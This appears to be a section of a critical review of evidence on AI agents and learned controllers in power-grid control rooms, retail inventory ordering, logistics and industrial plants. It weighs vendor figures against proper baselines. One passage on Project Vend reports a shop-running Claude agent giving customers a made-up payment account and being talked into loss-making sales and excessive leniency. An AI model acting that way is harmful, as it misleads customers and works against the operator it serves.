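The eight minutes OATI reports is the software's running time, while the 40 hours is human work. Spread over 700 requests, 40 hours is about 3.4 minutes of human attention for each. Genie spends less than a second on each request, and then a person reads the result. CAISO would save almost 12 hours of work a day if the nightly report saved reviewers one minute per request, and nothing if they reread everything to be safe. OATI doesn't give the reviewers' total time with the software, which is the figure CAISO originally wanted.

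Some of the smaller claims are more convincing. One is that looking up a procedure or a diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes, which is plausible and easy for CAISO to verify. OATI's marketing page *AI for grid operators* advertises a much larger cut, "from weeks to minutes", but nothing in the conference account supports that.

### What Genie might miss

The most serious error Genie can make is failing to flag a dangerous conflict between outages. Someone at the conference asked how to test for such misses. According to OATI's summary, the panel recommended comparing AI results with classical methods, validating each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defence, but gave no miss rate. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan don't give one either, though they wrote before most of the testing.

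Human review provides a second safeguard only for the requests people still read. Suppose seven of the 700 daily requests contain a serious problem, and Genie fails to flag 5% of such requests. Reviewers who read only the flagged requests would then miss about one serious problem every three days.

CAISO could measure Genie's miss rate by having analysts review a random sample of requests without seeing Genie's report, then comparing the two. If analysts reviewed every request this way, at seven problems a day they would find about 300 problem requests in 43 days. If Genie had flagged all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1%. The review would take analysts' time, but they did this work before Genie existed. CAISO also has years of past requests, including some in which staff found problems, and could run Genie on those first.

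### Assistants for the control room

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is developing an assistant to help operators respond to problems on the grid. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that drafts possible actions and a simulated copy of the grid that tests them. The software filters out actions that could cause serious disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest, since eGridGPT cannot carry out any of them.

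The published case study is much narrower than this design. A grid's real-time model and its planning model often use different names for the same equipment, and staff can take weeks to match them. A small language model, Mistral 7B, produced a list of matches within a minute. Choi and colleagues used the matched data to simulate one event. The simulated flow on a major transmission path and the simulated frequency at one point were close to those from the control system's own model.

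This is a sensible use of a language model, but the check is weak because the flow on one major path could look right even if the model had swapped two small lines elsewhere. Choi and colleagues don't report how many matches were wrong, and if staff have to check each one, they lose part of the time saved.

NLR's newer tool, SEA-IT, helps operators to deal with floods of alarms. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, gives an example in which many substations stop sending measurements. SEA-IT asks the operator three yes-or-no questions in turn:

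1. Should it restart the communications link?
2. Lines appear overloaded. Should it rerun the power flow?
3. Frequency is falling. Should it redispatch the power plants?

It then warns of a possible energy emergency and brings up the relevant NERC procedure.

The first two steps are fairly harmless, but the third changes the output of real plants. Asking about all three in the same yes-or-no form is a mistake, because an operator who has just agreed twice may well agree a third time without much thought. The example also begins with missing measurements, so the overloads could be the result of bad data. The third question should require data from a second source and show how much each plant's output would change.

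The example is hypothetical and illustrates a design. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) reports that SEA-IT runs on local computers and receives funding from the Department of Energy. The talk lists remaining obstacles, including confidential data that developers can't train on and extreme events that the AI has never seen. Neither talk gives results. Both treat cloud services as prohibited by NERC's security rules, although OATI reports that PNNL sees ways to build compliant cloud applications for control rooms.

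Germany's best-known example is GridCompanion, a read-only agent from Fraunhofer IOSB-AST. The institute reports first practical tests in its own control-room laboratory. It says the agent uses a European language model and takes its data through standard interfaces or from files that the control system exports (Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, 2025). GridCompanion runs entirely on the grid operator's own computers, so the data never leave the company (VDE, 2026).

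One motive for using an AI assistant is the shortage of staff. Training a control-room operator takes one to two years, according to Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future*. That is a good reason to want an assistant, but it also means some of the people checking its answers will be beginners. A laboratory test with experienced operators would not show how well beginners notice the assistant's mistakes.

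The American research institute EPRI has two tools at a similar stage. One is aLLarMa, an alarm assistant that answers questions in plain English, such as which alarms keep switching on and off. It keeps operational data separate from the language model, and EPRI (2026) claims that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations". This claim is too strong, because the separation may ensure that the listed alarms are real, but the language model still writes the explanation, which can be wrong. A 2026 update adds basic suggested actions, so errors in the explanation may now matter more.

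EPRI's other tool, Raphson, prepares grid studies. It drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, sets up batches of simulations and writes the report. It also stores lessons from each session and reuses them. This could make it more useful, but next year's agent will then differ from the one that passed this year's tests. A company should save a copy of the stored lessons with each study and repeat the tests as more lessons are added.

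EPRI presented aLLarMa and Raphson as demonstrations, without measured results. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025) does test general models on questions about the power sector, and it measures how stable their answers are over repeated runs. The same kind of test would be more useful to a grid operator if it were run on aLLarMa and Raphson.

### Planning studies and vendors' figures

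Companies report more impressive numbers. ThinkLabs AI (2026) worked with Southern California Edison on requests from customers who want a new or larger connection. Engineers spend an average of six hours on each request, and customers wait 30 to 35 days because of the backlog. ThinkLabs AI says its system produces recommendations and an engineering report in under 90 seconds.

The six hours include preparing the data, while the 90 seconds cover only the recommendations and the report. Most of the speed comes from a model trained to approximate power-flow calculations, not from a language model. A buyer would want to know how far its voltages and flows differ from those in a full calculation, especially on circuits close to their limits. Still, planning suits such a tool because engineers have time to run the full calculation before anyone builds or connects anything.

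Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, lists results for Enline's assistant for grid operators. Operators reportedly made decisions in 40–65% less time and accepted 70–85% of the assistant's recommendations, and voltage violations fell by up to 60%. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many accepted recommendations were right. The fall in violations is more interesting because it concerns the grid itself, but 60% is the best case. Mild weather or new equipment could also reduce violations, so the figure means little without a comparison to a similar part of the grid that didn't use the assistant.

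Other figures are targets. The American Public Power Association reported in 2025 that Hitachi and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, expected to cut the time for connection studies by 80%, a figure they announced at the start of their partnership.

POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes a project in which Siemens Energy and its partners want AI to suggest which lines to switch to relieve congestion. Their first phase will compare a prototype with conventional power-flow methods, which is the right baseline, and operators will review each suggestion before anyone acts on it. The project is one of 278 that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026. Nearly all of them are in a first phase meant to find out whether an idea works.

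The descriptions of two similar-sounding European efforts don't mention a language model, so they aren't evidence about language models. National Grid in Britain tried out a dashboard that uses data analysis to find the causes of alarms. The programme of a May 2026 VDE conference includes a talk on automation that the grid operator TenneT already uses and on further functions in pilot operation.

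The clearest case of write access is still the German pilot in which software copies details from documents into planning data. According to Haufe, a fixed workflow determines what happens after the model reads a document. Even in this pilot, then, the model has less freedom than the word "agent" suggests.

### Software that already acts on the grid

Other software has controlled parts of the grid for years without human approval. According to NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, many parts of the grid respond to disturbances automatically, for example by diverting power around a problem.

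Some of the best evidence comes from local grids. When a tree falls on a line, automated switches can isolate the damaged section and reconnect the customers on either side. In 2014, the US Department of Energy reviewed a year of such operations at five utilities and found that the switches reduced the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45%, and the total time customers spent without power by up to 51%.

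Fleets of batteries also act by themselves. In October 2019, a large generating unit in eastern Australia failed and the grid lost 748 MW. The market operator, AEMO, reported that home batteries in South Australia detected the falling frequency and discharged. Its report is stronger evidence than a vendor's statement because AEMO runs the grid and didn't sell the batteries.

Data centres can adjust their demand too. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI slowed or paused less urgent computing jobs on 256 AI chips. The chips used 25% less power for three hours while more urgent jobs continued. Emerald AI and its partners reported this result themselves, and the trial covered only a small part of one data centre.

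The closest precedent for AI in a transmission control room is a voltage controller trained by reinforcement learning, which its developers installed as a prototype in the Chinese province of Jiangsu in 2019. An earlier version was called Grid Mind and is unrelated to Argonne's GridMind. Diao, Shi and colleagues reported in 2020 that the controller exchanged data with the control system every five minutes and produced an answer in less than a second. They evaluated it on many real snapshots of the grid, which shows what its actions would do in a model but not how the real grid would behave over months under its control. The 2020 results also don't establish whether the controller stayed in use.

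None of these systems uses a language model to choose its actions. Each has a narrow set of actions, such as opening a switch or discharging a battery, and engineers can test most of the systems against a fixed rule. Their record supports automation with those properties, but it provides little evidence about an agent that interprets emails and decides for itself which tools to call.

### How far the evidence goes

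The table lists the main projects that use language models or agents, with the evidence a grid operator should request before relying on them.

| System | What it may do | Reported result | Reported by | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Read and advise | Over 500 requests in under eight minutes | Its vendor | Reviewers' total time, and the problems it missed |
| eGridGPT | Read and advise | Name matching in a minute instead of weeks | Its developers | The share of wrong matches |
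| GridCompanion | Read and advise | First tests in a laboratory | Its developers | Errors in a working control room |
| aLLarMa | Read and advise | Demonstration | Its developers | Wrong explanations and missed alarms |
| Raphson | Run simulations | Demonstration | Its developers | Errors in repeated runs of the same study |
| ThinkLabs AI's system | Run planning studies | A report in under 90 seconds | Its vendor | Differences from a full power flow |
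| Enline's assistant | Advise | 40–65% less decision time | An industry association | The baseline, and the results of accepted advice |
| German planning pilot | Write to planning data | Trial with real cases | A business publisher | How often staff correct its entries |

These projects show that language models probably save people time in reading, searching and preparing studies. How much time is uncertain, because the figures come almost entirely from the developers and often leave out the time people spend checking. The figures also can't be used to estimate how often the tools make harmful mistakes. Even for Genie, which OATI says is already in production, the published results cover speed but not missed problems.

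None of this evidence shows a language-model agent dispatching a transmission grid without a person's approval. In the control-room projects, the agent either has no way to act or proposes an action for an operator to accept. SEA-IT comes closest because it is designed to propose redispatching power plants, but an operator must still approve the proposal.

That finding covers only these projects, most of them American or German, and doesn't rule out such an agent elsewhere. China's two largest grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, have both announced large AI models for the power industry. An announcement alone doesn't show whether a model can send commands. Anyone who cites China as a precedent should be able to say which commands the model sends, who approves them and what happens when the model is wrong.

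## What deployments in supply chains and factories have shown

There is better evidence on automated decisions in supply chains than in power grids, in large part because they are easier to test there. A retailer can let new software order some of its products, leave similar ones to the old method and compare the results, but a grid operator has only one grid. However, the best supply chain evidence comes from software that contains no language model.

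### Ordering policies tested at large retailers

Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com have each let a trained neural network place real orders. Each network takes in figures such as past sales, forecasts, lead times and current stock, and returns one number, the quantity to order. It can't read a supplier's email or decide which program to call, so it is more like the learned voltage controller in Jiangsu than an agent.

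Amazon ran the best-controlled trial, reported in *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built a simulator from past sales data and used reinforcement learning to train an ordering policy in it. They then randomly assigned 10,000 real products to either this policy or Amazon's existing formula. Over 26 weeks, products under the new policy had about 12% less stock than those under the formula, give or take six percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue.

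A better formula might have achieved much of this. In the simulations before the trial, the standard formula earned 65% as much as an imaginary buyer who knows all future demand, and the trained policy earned 79%. A version of the formula with one adjustment for lead times earned 74%, closing almost two thirds of the gap between the standard formula and the policy. The live trial compared the policy only with the existing formula.

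*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports the same trial and two later ones. It puts the reduction in stock at 15.2% but finds no significant change in the reward, the measure of revenue minus costs that the policy is trained to maximise. The first simulator assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order. For the later trials, the researchers trained a new policy in a simulator that learned from past orders how much arrives and when. This policy held 11.1% more stock than the existing formula in one trial and 3.3% more in the other. Sales rose by 3.4% and 1.8%, and the reward by 3.5% and 2.7%. Judging the three trials by stock alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong policy. Some of the extra sales may have been taken from competing products in the comparison group, as in the milk example.

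Alibaba let software make final ordering decisions earlier than most companies. *AI vs. human buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains that its buyers had previously been free to ignore the software's recommendations. From August 2020 to November 2021, the company let algorithms place final orders at its online supermarket, Tmall Mart, and compared them with human buyers, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. During pandemic disruptions, the buyers ordered more than the algorithms but still ran out more often, because large orders took longer to arrive. The more advanced algorithm had learned how suppliers respond to large orders. The algorithms did best on slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes. People still handled products with frequent promotions and talked with suppliers, who sometimes share information that no model has. By the end, algorithms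 were reordering more than half of the products.

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepStock* that that system was expensive to maintain because it needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists. Alibaba therefore left many products to simpler methods. The successor covers all products with one network, because the researchers built in a target-stock rule like the one Baek and colleagues tested. The network only sets the target, based on past and forecast demand, and the rule calculates the order. Without this structure, a network has to learn by trial and error that it shouldn't place a large order when the warehouse is already full. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) at Amazon, in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, also build known features of good policies into the network, which they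 say can make it easier to interpret and more robust on new data.

Alibaba's results show how much a pilot can overstate a system's benefits. In July 2024, the company tried the new policy on a tenth of its international products, which then spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse relative to the other products. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and such products tend to improve a little without intervention because their poor results are partly bad luck. When Alibaba extended the policy to all international products in April 2025, the gain was one day. For domestic products it was two days. There was no distinguishable change in how often either group ran out.

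By then, too few products still used the old method for a comparison, so Alibaba simulated what that method would have ordered given the actual delivery times. The company estimates that the policy freed 350 million yuan held in stock and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. Columbia Business School puts these amounts at about $50 million and $1.8 million. By October 2025, the policy was ordering every product, across more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

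JD.com has published two field experiments. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports large savings from a trial in spring 2020, but it relied on volunteers and took place while China's economy was reopening. *ORPR* (2025) describes a trial in September 2025 in which JD.com let a newer model order 331 snack products for 30 days. Managers chose products for which staff rarely overrode the software, and the researchers matched these with similar products that stayed on the old method.

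Products managed by the new model had 5.3 fewer days of stock than the matched products, and their in-stock rate was 2.29% higher. However, the two groups had already differed a year earlier. After adjusting for that, the model's products had 4.1 fewer days of stock and a 0.47% higher in-stock rate, so most of the apparent gain in availability predated the model. In simulations of a major promotion, the model built up too little stock beforehand because its training data came mostly from ordinary days, and it needed further training on experts' decisions.

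| Trial | Compared with | Stock | Availability or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 10,000 products, published 2022 | Random control group | 12% less | No detectable change in revenue |
| Amazon, two later trials, published 2023 | Random control groups | 11.1% and 3.3% more | Sales up 3.4% and 1.8% |
| Alibaba, July 2024, products chosen for their problems | The other 90%, before and after | 9.5 days less | Stockout rate down 0.83% |
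| Alibaba, April 2025, nearly all products | Simulation of the old method | 1 to 2 days less | No clear change |
| JD.com, September 2025, 331 products | Matched products, a year earlier and during the trial | 4.1 days less | In-stock rate up 0.47% |

These trials are good evidence that software can order ordinary goods without a person approving each order, and do so slightly better than a decent formula. They are much weaker evidence about harmful decisions, because they report only averages. They also provide little evidence about language models, because a trained network of this kind normally gives the same answer to the same inputs, while the language models in the Beer Game study by Long and colleagues varied widely between identical runs.

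### What companies report about their agents

Companies that use language-model agents in logistics mostly report how much work the agents did. The most prominent is C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight transport. It said in an April 2025 press release that its agents had performed over three million shipping tasks, including more than a million price quotes and a million orders (C.H. Robinson, 2025). In slides for a May 2026 talk, the company cited "hundreds" of agents and "millions" of tasks (C.H. Robinson, 2026).

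The three million tasks completed up to April 2025 are a small share of C.H. Robinson's work. The company manages 37 million shipments a year, and each needs several tasks, such as a quote, an order, a pickup appointment and tracking. Even if each shipment needed only one task, three million would cover only about a twelfth of one year's shipments.

A count of completed tasks also includes those the agent got wrong. If an agent quotes $900 for a load that costs $1,100 to move, the quote counts as a completed task even though the company loses $200. To judge the agent, a buyer would need to know how often staff corrected it, what the uncorrected mistakes cost, and how many tasks led to complaints. Errors can also spread from one agent to another. In an overview by S&P Global (2025), C.H. Robinson describes an agent that passes data to a second agent, which updates the company's tracking platform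 and thereby its predicted arrival times.

The productivity figure is similarly hard to interpret. C.H. Robinson says its agents "have contributed to a 30% increase in productivity since 2023", but the statement doesn't specify how much of the increase came from the agents. In its earnings reports, the company measures productivity as shipments per person per day. That number also rises when managers cut staff or simplify procedures, and the company cut several thousand jobs over those years. The measure doesn't include the cost of the software or the quality of the service. The claim could still be true, because quoting prices from emails is a plausible use of a language model and a wrong quote costs a limited amount.

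Walmart's best-documented project is a negotiating chatbot from the company Pactum. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described it in a 2022 Harvard Business Review article whose authors included a Walmart manager. In a pilot in Canada, Walmart invited 89 suppliers of goods it uses rather than resells. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved and obtained longer payment terms.

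The chatbot followed structured scripts and predated ChatGPT, so the pilot doesn't show how a language-model agent would negotiate. The pilot also had no comparison group, and a polite letter with the same offer might have persuaded many of the same suppliers, whom Walmart's buyers had lacked the time to approach. Longer payment terms move money from the supplier to Walmart without making the supply chain cheaper to run. But the design was sensible, because Walmart set the range of acceptable terms in advance and began with contracts where a bad deal would do little harm.

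Walmart said in July 2025 that a system it calls self-healing inventory, which redirects surplus goods to stores that need them, had saved more than $55 million. To judge the company's figure, an outsider would need to know what the older planning software would have done with the same surplus and whether the total subtracts the cost of moving the goods.

### An agent with a shop and a bank balance

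One series of trials did use a language-model agent with real money, and its mistakes are openly described. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt below $0 and asked it not to order far more than the machine could hold.

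The business's funds fell from roughly $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month. The agent turned down $100 for a product worth $15, The Decoder reported, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Interest in the cubes began with one employee's light-hearted request, and Anthropic lists the agent's response to it among the things the agent did well, because it adapted to what customers wanted. The agent was also good at finding suppliers of unusual products. So its tendency to accommodate customers made it useful to them, but also helped them exploit it at the business's expense.

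For a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, added shops in New York and London, and gave the agent better tools, including customer records and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. The business became profitable, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said the most useful change was requiring the agent to look up both the price and the delivery date before promising either. Prices rose and waiting times grew longer, but the agent's promises became realistic.

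Adding a second agent as a chief executive worked less well. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits increased. Both agents ran on the same model, which may explain why the chief executive was as lenient as the shopkeeper.

Some mistakes in the second phase would have been more serious outside an office. The agent was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, although US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and it offered a security job at less than California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom in late 2025, journalists persuaded it to give away goods, including a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000. Anthropic concludes that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide.

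The trials don't show which change made the difference. Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations while the shops were running, says there is no clean break between the phases, and had no second shop under the old rules for comparison. The customers were also unusual, since many enjoyed testing the agent's limits. The losses are therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary shop would lose, but the testing is useful preparation for purchasing, where the agent would face professional negotiators. A company could easily copy two precautions by requiring the agent to look up cost and delivery time before every commitment and having the gateway reject any sale below cost.

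### Learned control of a chemical plant and of cooling

Factories and data centres have a longer record of machine-learning software controlling equipment. In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tested a reinforcement-learning controller at a chemical plant. The controller ran part of a distillation process for 35 consecutive days. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because the conventional controllers couldn't balance the liquid level against the changing supply of waste heat.

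The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa reported in March 2023 that after a year the controller had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control and had kept working through the seasons and after a maintenance shutdown. That is Yokogawa's own figure for one process, and because the baseline was manual control, savings should be smaller at plants whose conventional controllers already work well. In November 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its controllers were working together at a Saudi Aramco gas plant and had reduced the use of steam and a treatment chemical by 10 to 15%. The company calls them "autonomous control AI agents", but they use reinforcement learning and don't interpret text requests.

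In 2016, DeepMind reported that its software's recommendations, which operators carried out themselves, had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. By 2018, the software controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible settings and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system checked these settings against its own limits before applying them. The software discarded actions to which it assigned low confidence, and operators could switch back to the conventional rules at any time. DeepMind reported average savings of about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier.

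Those figures are historical and don't show how Google cools its data centres today, but the method has spread to other sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of 9% and 13% from tests of a related controller at two commercial sites. Former members of the DeepMind project also founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling.

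In both cases the conditions were unusually favourable:

- The software had a narrow goal, such as using less energy at a given temperature, and nobody had to interpret a request.
- Dense sensors showed the effect of each action within minutes or hours.
- Engineers knew the safe range of each setting, and conventional equipment enforced it.
- Trained operators and a working control method were already there to take over.

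These conditions matter more than the choice of learning method, because a company that has them can limit and test many kinds of controller. Most proposals for language-model agents involve work where at least one condition is missing, since the agents' appeal is their promised ability to handle vague requests and unmeasured situations. Failure can be dangerous even when all the conditions are met. A distillation column can catch fire, so the plant's ordinary safety systems stay in place whatever the learned controller does.

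### Agents for factory scheduling

Factory scheduling falls between these cases. The goal is clear and a solver can check a schedule, but broken machines and urgent orders keep changing the problem. Most research on language models for this work still uses simulations. In *ReflecSched*, Cao and Yuan (2025) studied factories where jobs arrive and machines fail during production. They found that a language model asked directly for the next step made poor use of long descriptions, neglected well-known scheduling rules and did not look far enough ahead.

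Their remedy was to simulate several simple rules, have the model summarise the results, and use the summary to guide the next decision. This beat the direct approach in about 71% of comparisons. It also did better than any single rule used throughout, and about as well as the best rule for each case.

The last comparison should matter most to a factory, because a program that can already simulate several rules can also pick the one with the best result without a language model. The agent would have to improve on that by using information that the simulation lacks, such as a foreman's note that a machine is running hot. A simulated factory can't measure that benefit because it gives every model the same clean data. A fairer trial would have an agent and a planner each update the due dates and machine times from the same real messages, then use one solver to build both schedules.

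### Why pilots stall

The most quoted figure is that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents and so has an interest in the subject. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public projects. They found that 60% of organisations had looked at AI tools built for a company's specific tasks, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production.

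By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that started a pilot completed it successfully. The 95% includes organisations that never started one. The sample also isn't representative, and a project without a measurable profit after a few months may be too new to show one. The interviews are more useful than the percentage. Interviewees complained that the tools didn't learn from corrections, didn't retain context from earlier work and fitted badly into existing procedures.

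An earlier RAND study, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, 2024), examined why AI projects fail but did not estimate how often. It drew on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. The most commonly reported cause was managers misunderstanding or miscommunicating the problem, followed by poor data, enthusiasm for the newest technology, missing infrastructure and problems too hard for AI. Engineers may be inclined to blame managers, and most of the interviewees' experience was with older machine learning. But a better model wouldn't remove the first four causes, because they don't depend on the model's ability.

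Gartner, a consultancy, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or weak risk controls. This is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on such projects, so it shouldn't count as a measurement.

Xie and colleagues say that Alibaba's earlier algorithm worked, but much of the product range stayed on a simpler method that a few engineers and one or two scientists could maintain. They call the need for constant tuning a dealbreaker. This need is easy to miss in a pilot, because the people who built the system are still there to look after it.

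Companies that use agents also have to pay people to supervise them. If 50 staff correct an agent's entries during a pilot of 1,000 orders a day, handling 20,000 orders a day would take 1,000 staff at the same error rate and workload. The savings therefore depend on having staff check a smaller share of orders after the pilot, and even a successful pilot may never have tested whether that is safe.

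### When a stock error can't be put right

Retailers can learn from live mistakes more safely than grid operators can. If software orders 50 bottles of shampoo too many, the shop sells them next month. Retailers also gather evidence faster. At one decision per product per week, Amazon's trial would contain 260,000 decisions in half a year. A dispatch agent would need about two and a half years to make that many. The retail decisions aren't independent, but a retailer can at least spread them over many products and places.

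This advantage is smaller when one system orders everything. Alibaba's single network is cheaper to maintain than the separate models it replaced, but a wrong input or a bad retraining could now affect a million combinations of product and warehouse at once. The company might be able to correct any one of these errors but lack the staff, lorries or cash to correct them all in the same week. The limit on total orders and the reorder formula that guards against shortages matter most then.

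For some goods, a single error can cause serious harm. A hospital can usually manage a week's surplus of a medicine, but a patient may die if the medicine runs out. The agent's target should therefore count shortages of critical medicines separately, because an average stockout rate gives insulin the same weight as shampoo. With food, a surplus is also a problem because products such as milk spoil. If an agent sends frozen fish to a warehouse without a freezer, correcting the order the next morning won't make the fish safe to eat.

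Just-in-time factories keep so little stock that a small mistake quickly stops production. Suppose a car plant builds 60 cars an hour and keeps two hours' worth of seats. An agent postpones one delivery, and the replacement takes six hours to arrive. The line stops for four hours, and the plant builds 240 fewer cars. Because the load of seats was inexpensive, a cap on the value of each order would not have prevented the decision. The hard limit has to be a minimum stock of seats, large enough to last until a replacement can arrive. If the plant doesn't keep that much stock, a person should approve any change to the delivery.
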